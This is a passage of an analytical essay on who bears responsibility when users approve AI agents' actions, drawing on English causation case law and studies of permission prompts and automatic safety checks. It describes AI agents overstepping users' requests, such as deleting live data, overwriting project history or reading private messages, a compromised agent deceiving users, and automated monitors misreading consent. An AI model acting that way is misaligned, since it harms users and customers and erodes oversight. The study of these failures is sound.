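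Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people take on greater moral responsibility when agents explain consequences, but they infer this from seeing people take on more decisions. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on their broader score for meaningful human control, which included a rating of how responsible participants held themselves and the robot. The participants came from the researchers' university and personal contacts, and the researchers wrote the consequences by hand, whereas a real agent would have to work them out. Only about half the participants noticed any difference between the two robots, although one passed them 71% of the decisions and the other 19%, so people can evidently misjudge how much they are in charge of.

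Still, the finding suggests that approval steps could let users take over the decision themselves. An employee who learns what volume 7 might contain may want to say "leave that one, I'll look at it myself", which a prompt with only yes and no doesn't allow.

### How demanding the conditions should be

Hardly any choice is fully informed and free. People sign mortgages they only half understand and tick boxes saying they have read terms they haven't. Dougherty cites many studies in which patients and research participants failed to understand basic facts even after someone explained them. If valid consent required understanding all of those facts, much ordinary medicine would be malpractice. If only fully informed approvals counted, users could disown almost any action that turned out badly.

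One reply is to require less understanding from everyone. Bromwich and Millum (2013) hold that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand everything they ought to have been told. In a later version of their view, which Dougherty discusses, the person has to understand only that they are consenting, how to agree or refuse, and what they are agreeing to. The employee meets this standard because they know that clicking yes will delete volume 7. But whoever asks for approval still has a duty to disclose the important facts, so the weaker standard doesn't excuse a prompt that left them out.

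A better reply is that information and freedom come in degrees, and that the amount required should rise with the stakes. Medicine already does this, since a nurse doesn't have to explain the remote risks of a clean needle to every patient, but a surgeon has to explain much more before an operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists risk and impact among the factors that raise the standard, along with the practitioner's conflicts of interest and lack of supervision. The underlying reason, according to Dougherty, is that too low a standard leaves people unprotected, while too high a standard stops them from dealing with each other in valuable ways. Sterz and colleagues likewise ask only that a supervisor be effective enough for the setting.

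So "Delete volume 3?" may be good enough for old test data that anyone can restore within two days. An irreversible deletion of live bookings needs far more than that, especially if the developer benefits when users click through quickly. Responsibility can also come in degrees. An employee who knew that some program was using volume 7, but not which one, knew enough to stop and ask. Their approval counts for more than a blind click but less than a fully informed decision.

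This is hard to apply because how much the employee needs to know depends on what the volume contains, and the employee doesn't know that. The prompts for volumes 3 and 7 look identical. The sensible solution is to treat a deletion as high-stakes until someone or something has established that it isn't. Hossain and colleagues' monitor does roughly this by reporting missing evidence as "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe. The duty to find out falls first on the developer, because the employee can't tell from the prompts which deletion needs a closer look.

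This kind of caution takes time. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people spent about 33 seconds on each decision with the best prompt, twice as long as with the short description. An employee who answers thirty such prompts a day would spend more than 15 minutes on them, and might soon want to click "always allow". Users can therefore realistically meet high standards for approval only if agents rarely ask for it.

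## Whether approving is the same kind of choice as acting on information

Even if the employee at the rental firm gets an excellent prompt, takes half a minute to read it and freely clicks yes, the case may still differ from the lockpicking class. The pupil there both chose the burglary and carried it out. The employee also makes a choice, but the agent does the deleting. If agreeing to an act is weaker than performing it, even a well-informed approval won't put the agent back in the teacher's position.

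English judges have had to decide how much this difference matters, mostly in heroin cases. They start from an account of causation by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré.

### How a later choice breaks the link

Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959) deals with cases in which one person creates a danger and a second then makes use of it. If the second acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts, and the two are not acting together, the law normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility for the result. In one example, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. The flames are about to die when a stranger pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that the stranger, not the smoker, caused the forest fire. If an ordinary breeze had revived the flames instead, the smoker would have caused it.

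They think the law should draw the line there because people already do. Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law* that they argue the courts' principles rest on distinctions people make in everyday causal judgments. The forest would not have burned without the cigarette, the petrol or the oxygen in the air, but most people would name only the stranger with the petrol as the cause. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds good support in experimental psychology for the two main principles in their account, which concern abnormal events and human choices.

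They also think that the central case of causing is a person moving an object directly, and that we understand less direct causing by analogy with it. Influencing a person is not much like pushing an object. In *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), the Court of Appeal repeats a comparison by another legal scholar, Glanville Williams: I can urge you to do something and make it much more likely that you will, but I don't cause you to do it in the way I cause a kettle to boil by putting it on the stove. This part of the account is open to dispute. *Causing Things and Doing Things* considers the objection that even a push works through muscles and tendons, so direct and indirect causing may have the same structure.

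Judges generally don't treat one adult as the cause of what another decides to do, mainly because they respect the decisions of informed adults of sound mind. They make exceptions for people who are young or vulnerable, and for people who act under duress or because of a deception or mistake. But Blomberg denies that this legal rule settles who is morally to blame.

### Two heroin cases

In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man asked Simon Kennedy for something to make him sleep. Kennedy told him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it over, according to *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008). The man injected himself, gave back the empty syringe and died shortly afterwards. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter. *R v Simon Kennedy (2005)* (2005), a summary from LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, records that the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction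 because a jury could see the two men as engaged in a single activity of administering the drug.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, disagreed and quashed the conviction. It was asked when someone who supplies a drug is guilty of manslaughter if another person freely injects it and dies, and it answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never."

*R v Cato* (1976) had the opposite outcome. According to the law report, Anthony Farmer produced a bag of heroin and some syringes one night in July 1974 at the house he shared with Ronald Cato. He and Cato injected each other several times, each filling his own syringe with as much as he wanted and then handing it to the other. By morning both were struggling to breathe. First aid revived Cato, but Farmer died. Cato was sentenced to four years for manslaughter, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. It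 held that a victim's consent is not generally a defence to manslaughter, although it might be relevant to whether the defendant had been reckless or grossly negligent.

Responsibility in these cases depended on who gave the injection, not who planned it. The man in *Kennedy* took a syringe that someone else had prepared, but he injected himself, so Kennedy was not held responsible. Farmer did more of the planning. He brought the heroin, measured his own dose and asked for the injection, but Cato was still held responsible because he gave it with Farmer's consent, and that consent did not relieve him.

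The judges did not find the distinction easy to maintain. In *R v Rogers*, a man held a tourniquet round a friend's arm while the friend injected himself. According to the LCCSA's summary, the Court of Appeal held that he had played a part in the mechanics of the injection, which was enough for manslaughter. The House of Lords later rejected that decision in *Kennedy*, so physically helping with someone else's injection still counts only as helping.

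Consent failed in *Cato* partly because English law limits people's ability to agree to serious bodily harm. It gives them much more freedom over their property, so anyone may ask a friend to throw out their old furniture. The case therefore gives no reason to doubt that a user can permit the deletion of their own files. It is relevant here only to a narrower point: permission can make an act acceptable, but it doesn't by itself change who performed it, just as a patient who agrees to an operation hasn't performed it.

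A break in the causal chain does not necessarily clear the first person of responsibility. In *Kennedy*, supplying the heroin was a crime no matter who injected it. Kennedy could also have been liable as an accomplice if the man had committed a crime by injecting himself. The House of Lords ruled out accomplice liability only because injecting yourself is not an offence. So when the later choice harms other people, as it does the rental firm's customers, the earlier contributor may still bear considerable responsibility.

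### What the person has to know

Nobody knows everything about a choice, so courts have had to decide which facts matter. In December 2026, the UK Supreme Court considered whether a person must know what the supplier of a drink or drug hopes will happen. Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher aged 69, died in 2015, probably from a combination of whisky and a prescribed sedative. According to the court's summary of the case, *R v Field* (2026), the prosecution alleged that Benjamin Field killed him by giving him alcohol or the sedative or by smothering him. Field had pretended to be in a loving relationship with Farquhar, who had changed his will in Field's favour. A jury convicted Field of murder.

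Field's first appeal failed in 2021. The judges compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a companion has promised to help if anything goes wrong, when the companion secretly means to let him drown. They reasoned that Farquhar thought he was drinking with someone who would look after him, so he didn't know how dangerous the evening was.

In April 2026, a different panel of the Court of Appeal rejected this reasoning and quashed the conviction. It said there was no evidence that Farquhar had thought himself in any danger from whisky, or that the prospect of Field's help had affected his decision to drink it. The Supreme Court agreed. It ruled that *Kennedy* remains good law, and that a supplier's secret wish for someone's death doesn't by itself make that person's decision to drink uninformed, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over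 causation in Benjamin Field murder case*. Hits Radio's *Benjamin Field to face retrial for murder of Peter Farquhar* reports that Field now faces a retrial.

According to the April judgment, it would have made a difference if Field had secretly given Farquhar the sedative. Farquhar's decision to drink the whisky would then not have been fully informed, because it would have been much more dangerous than he realised.

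The deciding factor, then, is whether people know what they are doing and how dangerous it is, and they can know that without knowing anybody's motives. A developer who writes in the prompt that a deletion can be undone for 48 hours, when it is in fact final, puts the employee in the weak swimmer's position. Leaving out what the agent found on volume 7 is somewhat like hiding the sedative, because in both cases the person can't tell how dangerous the act is.

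### Who acts last

The heroin cases suggest a simple argument that approving is different from acting on information. If a chatbot explains how to delete a volume and the user then deletes it, the user acts last, like the man who injected himself. If an agent proposes the deletion and carries it out once the user agrees, the agent acts last, like Cato. On this argument, the employee's approval is like Farmer's, and whoever is responsible for the agent is responsible for the deletion.

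But Cato was a person who could have looked at the syringe and refused. Hart and Honoré trace a harm back through physical events until they reach a free human act, and a program carrying out a command is a physical event, like the breeze in the bracken. The employee's click is the last human act before volume 7 disappears, which makes the employee look more like the man who injected himself in *Kennedy*. The agent's proposal corresponds to the prepared syringe, and the deletion program to the plunger.

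I would not rely much on which comparison sounds better, because an agent can resemble Cato at one moment and a plunger at another.

Whether approving is the same kind of choice as acting on information depends on how much remains to be decided after the approval. If the software runs exactly the command on the screen, nothing remains to be decided, and it hardly matters that a machine carries out the last step, just as it hardly matters that a fuse keeps burning after someone lights it. But if the employee approves a plan that says "remove unused storage", the agent still has to work out which volumes are unused. The employee has then agreed to let the agent make a choice, and knows less about the result than Farmer did about his syringe.

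Even for a single exact command, the doctrine clears the developer only if the two contributors weren't acting together. Defenders of approval often say that the user and the agent carry out one task together, which is why the deletion counts as the user's own. If so, the click is part of a joint effort and not an independent intervention. People who use the doctrine to clear the developer can reply that the employee and the developer, the only two people involved, have never met and share no plan. That seems correct, but they can then no longer describe the user and the agent as partners.

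### What else differs

Information is usually general, and the user has to apply it. Someone who asks a chatbot how to reduce a storage bill may learn that unused volumes cost money and that a certain command deletes them. The chatbot has no access to the account, so the user must look through it, decide that a particular volume is unused and put its number into the command. A mistake in any of these steps is the user's own. At an approval step, the agent has already chosen the volume and written the command, and the user sees only the result.

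The agent or its developer also chooses which options the user sees. A person working directly in the cloud account can rename a volume, copy it, look inside it or leave it for later, but an approval prompt may offer only "yes", "no" and "always allow". An employee who would have copied the volume first may not think to do so, because the prompt doesn't mention it.

Acting on information also takes more effort than approving an action. Finding a volume and typing a command takes a few minutes, during which the employee may remember that the booking system moved to new storage last month. A click leaves little time to reconsider. Effort matters because it gives people that time. It has no moral value in itself, since a poisoner who needs only a second is just as guilty as one who needs an hour. A prompt that makes the employee type the volume's name therefore restores some of the time for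 second thoughts.

Refusing an agent's action also differs from declining advice. A person can decline a chatbot's advice by doing nothing, and nobody will notice. If the employee does nothing at an approval step, the volume stays safe, but the job is left unfinished and the prompt stays on the screen. The employee has to refuse actively, and the agent may then ask why or propose the same deletion again ten minutes later. This makes approving easier than refusing, though the employee can still refuse.

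### The case for treating them alike

These differences don't show that the employee's click is less than a full act. A government minister may spend no more than ten seconds signing a deportation order that civil servants proposed and wrote, and other people will put the person on the plane. We still say that the minister deported that person, and we wouldn't accept "it was only a signature" as an excuse.

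People also often adopt other people's ideas. A diner who orders the fish because the waiter suggested it has still ordered the fish, though the restaurant wrote the menu and the kitchen does the cooking. The employee is in some ways more of an author than the diner, because the employee started the job by asking for the account to be tidied.

The employee also holds a veto, so they can prevent the action from starting, not just interrupt it. In *R v Blaue* (1975), a man stabbed an 18-year-old woman, a Jehovah's Witness, who refused the blood transfusion that would have saved her life. The Court of Appeal held that the stabbing still caused her death and that her refusal of treatment did not break the causal link. The court relied partly on the principle that violent people must take their victims as they find them, so the case is a limited guide to software. But it illustrates that we treat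 failing to stop a harm already under way differently from starting one. At an approval step, no harm is under way, and the deletion starts only because the employee says yes.

Information can be as specific as an approval prompt. If a user gives a chatbot a list of the firm's storage volumes and asks which to remove, it may reply with a complete command to delete volume 7. The chatbot has then picked the target and framed the choice, even though the user will run the command. Anyone who thinks approval is a lesser kind of choice because the agent conceived the action has to say the same about the choice to run this command.

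### Four ways to delete volume 7

Four versions of the story, in which the user does progressively less, make it easier to see where the important change comes.

| What the user did | Who or what picked volume 7 | What remained to be decided afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Typed a command learned from a chatbot | The user | Nothing |
| Pasted a command that the chatbot wrote | The chatbot | Nothing |
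| Clicked yes to the same command from an agent | The agent | Nothing, if the software runs exactly what it showed |
| Gave standing approval last week | The agent | Whether to delete volume 7 at all |

Pasting a command and clicking to approve it are very similar, because in both cases software chose the volume and wrote the command, and a person triggered it. Pasting takes a little longer and requires the user to open the right window, but that difference seems too small to affect blame much. So if pasting the command counts as acting on information, clicking to approve it does too.

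The user who typed the command did more of the thinking, so they can less easily say that someone else's mistake misled them. But that user isn't necessarily better informed, because a person can act last without knowing what the act will do. Someone who types the number 7 without looking inside the volume knows no more about the bookings than someone who clicks yes.

The large change comes with standing approval. Last week's click is still the last human act before the deletion, so Hart and Honoré's method traces the deletion back to it. But the user who clicked knew nothing about volume 7 and chose only to let the agent choose. The user may have been foolish to do that, and can be to blame for it, but it wasn't a free, deliberate and informed decision to delete this volume. Approving a vague plan falls somewhere between the third and fourth rows, depending on how much the plan leaves open.

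### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes instructed from uninstructed acts, and direct harms from harms that come about through a third party's free action. Approval affects only the first distinction. An agent that deletes volume 7 after the user approves is more like the financial adviser who follows a client's orders. But the agent still deletes the volume itself, just as the adviser still moves the money, so on Anthropic's scheme the harm is direct and the agent is not in the position of the teacher in the lockpicking class. Anthropic also allows that the adviser who followed orders may have acted wrongly.

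Elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to be especially careful about destructive actions, and says that pausing for a person to confirm is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. In its guidance on working with other AI agents, it tells Claude to check consequential approvals against other available information, particularly when the action is harmful or irrevocable. Claude should therefore weigh an approval. If Claude had seen tomorrow's bookings on volume 7 and the user had quickly said yes, the mismatch would be a reason to ask again.

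In the September 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI told models to assume that limiting side effects is part of any task, especially when they are harmful or irreversible, even if the user hasn't mentioned them. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. On a natural reading of the earlier version, that assumption still applies after the user approves an action. Suppose the approval prompt for volume 7 sits on the screen over lunch, and the booking system starts writing to the volume in the meantime. The employee comes back and clicks yes to a description that is no longer true. To avoid an irreversible side effect, the model should stop and tell the employee that the description is out of date.

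Neither Anthropic's constitution nor that version of the Model Spec treats approval as ending the model's own duty of care. Both describe how a model should behave, not who is to blame when it fails. But a developer that expects its model to keep checking after the user approves an action can hardly argue that the model had nothing more to get right after that point.

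## Whether people judge the actions they approve

An employee who approves the deletion of volume 7 makes a real decision only if they consider whether to delete it. People can click yes without judging the action, as they might dismiss a cookie notice, and the approval log looks the same either way. Anyone who bases responsibility on approvals therefore needs to know how often people judge what they approve.

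### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic published the most direct test in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ever ran.

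Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automatic check that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through. These results suggest that human approval would add little protection to the automatic check, though people might look harder at approval prompts if they saw very few of them.

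Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the software's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points rather than tracking the same people as they tire.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no customers who might lose a booking. An employee at the rental firm might look harder at a deletion, but may also have answered thousands of prompts over several months, not just fifty. The study covered only one vendor's product. Anthropic published it in an announcement promoting the new default, where it also said that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The company might, even unintentionally, have chosen commands that its software is good at catching. But the gap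 is very large. Even if people working on their own systems rejected twice as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve nearly three-quarters of them.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

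### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this high rate suggests many people click through by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

The approval rate by itself doesn't show that users are careless. Suppose that one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous. Someone who refused only the dangerous prompts would approve 99.95% of them all. Real users refuse 3%, or 60 in every 2,000, so nearly all of their refusals must be for other reasons, such as a command that seems pointless. Someone who refused 60 prompts at random would have the same approval rate as someone who read every word and refused 60. To tell them apart, you need to know whether each would refuse the dangerous prompt, which the approval rate doesn't show.

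Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look more closely at plans. That may be right, but a plan is also a draft, and people reject drafts because they want something different. Most of these rejections may therefore have nothing to do with danger.

The same invented rate, one dangerous action in 2,000 prompts, helps explain why people stop reading. At 10 seconds per prompt, finding that action takes about five and a half hours, provided the reader doesn't miss it. Ten seconds may be optimistic. At the pace of the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues, it would take roughly 9 hours with the shortest prompt and 18 with the most helpful one.

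Many users let agents take some actions without asking them first. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad in practice, such as allowing any Python code. About 62% had either switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

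Experience can change how people supervise an agent, as well as make them careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites usage records in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them have apparently switched from answering approval requests to watching the agent work, which may suit them better.

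### Complacency, bias and habit

Psychologists described this behaviour long before AI agents existed. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on two related failings. Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, and it appears mostly when other tasks compete for people's attention. Automation bias leads people to miss problems that the system doesn't report (errors of omission) and to follow its advice when it is wrong (errors of commission). If the employee deletes volume 7 because the agent proposed it, that is an error of commission.

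Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that practice doesn't cure complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Research on security warnings also shows that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it (habituation). A firm that responds to the lost bookings by telling its staff to read prompts more carefully is therefore unlikely to achieve much.

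Many users of coding agents also say they don't read permission requests carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. These are self-reports, so people are probably less careful than they say.

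In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest it was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Careless approval is therefore not limited to careless people, and firms may not be able to prevent it by giving the job to someone else. Developers seem to treat the code as their work and approval prompts as interruptions to it.

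Knowing the risks isn't enough to make people review actions closely either. Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show whether hearing about incidents makes people less careful.

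People also don't reliably notice when an agent acts against them. In an experiment with 303 participants, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

### When people do look

Other studies have found much better results than Anthropic's. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

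A second group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, and people had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. People in every group felt highly in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how many unrequested actions they blocked.

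Some of those approvals were sensible. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many of us would welcome, and 30 of the 34 people who were asked about every action allowed it. Approving a clearly dangerous command is almost always a failure of attention, but approving something you didn't ask for isn't necessarily one.

Even so, people in Yan's simulation did far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, most likely because bad actions were more common. They made up more than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation and half in Hossain and colleagues' study, where people also did far better than Anthropic's testers, who met only one bad action in a whole session. The studies differ in many other ways, including how plainly the prompts described the action. But if people miss bad actions because they are rare, those approving real actions are likely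 to do even worse, since real dangers are rarer still.

This suggests asking less often and choosing the moments better. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, presents a way to calculate those moments. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If it asks after every step, the user spends most of the time confirming good work, but if it asks only at the end, the user has to search the whole sequence for the first mistake and the agent has to redo everything from there. The model works backwards from the last step, using the chance of success at each step and the time needed to confirm steps, find mistakes and redo work, to find the checkpoints that keep the expected total time lowest.

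The study tested this with 48 people supervising simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the calculated checkpoints cut the time per task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early, but when it came late, the extra checks took slightly more time than they saved.

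The model has two shortcomings when applied to a storage account. It counts only time, so it treats a wrong item in a shopping basket as equally bad as an erased database if both take equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The model also assumes that a person who checks a step can tell whether it is right, which Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do.

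Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied how people supervise an agent on websites designed to manipulate their visitors, for example with boxes ticked in advance. The 22 participants did some tasks alone and in others watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent, stopping the recording if they disagreed. They avoided more of the manipulation when supervising than when working alone for 10 of the 16 kinds tested, the same amount for 4 and less for 2. The agent itself may account for part of the improvement, since the researchers had picked the one that resisted manipulation best. Participants also noticed less of the page when supervising, because they followed the agent's path and ignored the rest. But when the agent asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, they almost always examined what it was about to do. People therefore seem to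 judge an action before approving it when the agent asks only occasionally and the action clearly matters.

### Inattention as an excuse

Suppose the employee says, "I didn't read it. After the first fifty, I just clicked." This could be an excuse, because the employee didn't know what they were approving, or an admission of fault, because ten seconds of reading would have told them at least that it was a deletion. Ordinarily we would call their failure to read it negligence.

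Habituated people click when the box appears, without deciding each time not to read it. If they have little control over their attention at that moment, it seems unfair to blame them for the lapse. According to the tracing argument, the blame belongs to an earlier choice. For example, a driver who falls asleep at the wheel has no control as the car leaves the road, but did have control when setting off after a night without sleep. The argument works only if the earlier choice was free and the person could have foreseen roughly where it would lead.

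A user who turns off the prompts before running an agent on a live account easily meets both conditions. So does a user who has read about agents deleting databases but stops reading the prompts anyway. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew about incidents can't claim they had no warning.

Tracing is harder to apply to someone who drifted into the habit. It was reasonable to approve, without reading, the fortieth request to run the same harmless test, and the forty-first. No single unread approval made a disaster likely, and the employee may never have chosen to stop reading. A defender of tracing can reply that people notice their own habits. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents reported that they had become less careful, and once you know this about yourself, carrying on as before is a choice. That seems right, but it applies only to people who have noticed the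 change.

The argument is weaker when the design produces the habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let actions through automatically, some to escape hundreds of prompts per session. The paper concludes that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to "always allow". If so, the employee's carelessness is partly the result of the developer's decision to show so many prompts with so little information. Like the employee, the developer chose freely, but the result of the developer's choice was far easier to foresee, because developers can see how thousands of people behave and the employee knows only their own case.

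The developer's fault doesn't cancel the employee's, because blame has no fixed total. But the design can leave the employee without a reasonable alternative, and nobody is at fault for failing to do what they couldn't reasonably have done. Reading all 2,000 prompts in the earlier example may be too much to ask, but the employee could have read only the alarming ones. If one prompt in fifty concerns a deletion, that leaves 40 to read, which takes less than seven minutes. 76.6% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they already check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. So an employee who misses a prompt that begins with "Delete" has a poor excuse, but they have a much better one if the danger was hidden in a routine-looking command, such as one that runs a setup script whose contents the prompt doesn't show.

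The time it takes to read the prompts is also a weaker excuse when someone else bears the loss. Five and a half hours of an employee's time might cost the rental firm €220. If approving the one dangerous prompt would cost customers €9,000, reading every prompt is worthwhile even if the employee catches the dangerous one only one time in twenty. But the employee may not be free to spend those hours. If the firm expects the account to be tidy by noon, it has decided that nobody will read the prompts, and it deserves most of the criticism.

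### What a developer owes once it knows

A developer that knows most people miss even an obvious danger, and still cites a click as proof of a decision, comes close to passing off its own responsibility as the user's. It should at least tell its customers how often people miss such dangers. A firm that expects its staff to catch nearly every bad deletion may go without backups, but it probably won't if it knows they may catch one in seven. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its figure, even though doing so also helped sell auto mode.

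Disclosure alone isn't enough if the developer can easily improve the approval prompts. But the developer shouldn't remove them without replacing them. In Anthropic's test, that would have let through the 143 dangerous commands that people stopped.

One improvement is to have the agent work in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where it can do little damage, and ask for approval only when it needs to reach outside. Wang and colleagues report that Anthropic found this cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%, but they add that the protection depends on setting up the sandbox correctly. In the earlier example, the same cut would leave 320 of the 2,000 prompts, and reading them all would take 53 minutes instead of five and a half hours.

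Developers should also stop treating fatigue as permission. Salerno and colleagues warn against reading repeated approvals as a stable preference. When a product offers "always allow" to someone who has just clicked yes thirty times, their answer is often a request to stop the questions rather than a judgement about the action. The developer could honour that request by asking fewer pointless questions, without giving the agent permanent permission to delete things, which the user may not have wanted.

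In auto mode, Anthropic's software sets aside a user's broadest standing approvals, because they would let commands skip the automatic check. This is sensible, but it means Anthropic doesn't regard those approvals as good evidence that a command is safe. It would be awkward for the company to cite the same approvals as grounds for blaming a user who lost a database in manual mode.

### When software does the approving

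The first of five principles in Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* is keeping humans in control. People who approve most of the dangerous commands aren't exercising much control, so replacing them with a model takes away less than it seems to. In auto mode, they can still write rules, watch the work and stop it. It is harder to decide who is responsible for the mistakes that remain.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, reports a test of the automatic check on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, compared with 11% in the study with the testers. The real actions were probably harder to spot because an agent that oversteps in this way usually seems to be solving the user's problem. Some were included only because an employee had refused them, so careful people do sometimes catch what the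 software misses. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Suppose that the rental firm's agent runs in auto mode and the check lets it delete volume 7. The developer can't say that the user approved the deletion, because no one did. The agent proposed it, a second model allowed it, and in Anthropic's case the same company built both. On the shared view, the developer was already responsible when users approved actions. But it has now lost its best argument that someone else is responsible, and it has taken on a new task, judging whether actions are safe, which it can do well or badly.

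The developer may reply that the user approved the mode. Whether that reply works depends on how the user ended up in it. Someone who starts using Claude Code and never opens the settings gets auto mode because Anthropic chose it for them, and using a product with its ordinary settings is hardly a decision about deletions. Someone who reads the published miss rates and then switches auto mode on has made a real choice, but it covers only a general risk, and they can't accept that risk on behalf of the customers. A patient who picks a surgeon knowing the complication rate accepts that complications happen, but doesn't agree to a careless operation. Similarly, a user can accept that a well-built check will sometimes fail without excusing a developer that built it badly.

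How the user uses the mode matters more than having chosen it. If the employee ignores Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing sensitive changes and lets the agent work unsupervised on the production account, the loss of volume 7 is quite easy to trace to that decision. It wouldn't be in a case like PocketOS, because nobody there had meant the agent to touch live data.

Automatic checks also raise the problem of approval, because the software has to work out what the user has authorised. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the check took this to cover forcibly overwriting the project's history. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for something similar. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence".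 If the check treats "tidy the account" as covering the deletion of volume 7, the record may show that the user authorised the deletion, when the developer's software misread what the user said.

Even in auto mode, Claude Code goes back to manual prompts after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the agent may also ask the user about a blocked action. These requests are rare and made for a reason, so the employee has much less excuse for not reading them. The employee may still say yes. In one of Yan's groups, a model had screened the actions first and passed all seven unrequested ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them. But if the software has already blocked the deletion of volume 7 once, and tells the employee that it did so because a live service is using the volume, an employee who clicks yes can't plausibly blame the habit of clicking.

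## Whom observers and users blame after an approved action

When the bookings disappear, the customers, the employee's manager and perhaps a jury will decide whom to blame, and few of them will have thought much about intervening choices. Psychologists study such judgements by giving people short stories in which a person and an AI system both contribute to harm. The results can show whether an approval step is likely to make the employee a moral crumple zone, but not whether the employee deserves the blame.

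### The same act by a person and by an AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments, each with 50 to 160 people from the UK and the US. In the basic story, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system works out for itself that the best way is to hack into hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the loss, was to blame for it and could have foreseen it. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without Brown's contribution and without the AI's.

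Other versions changed who decided on the hacking, or swapped the roles so that the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. The average blame ratings were as follows.

| What happened | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person ordered the hack and the AI carried it out | 87 | 47 |
| The person asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
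| The AI ordered the hack and the person carried it out | 87 | 57 |
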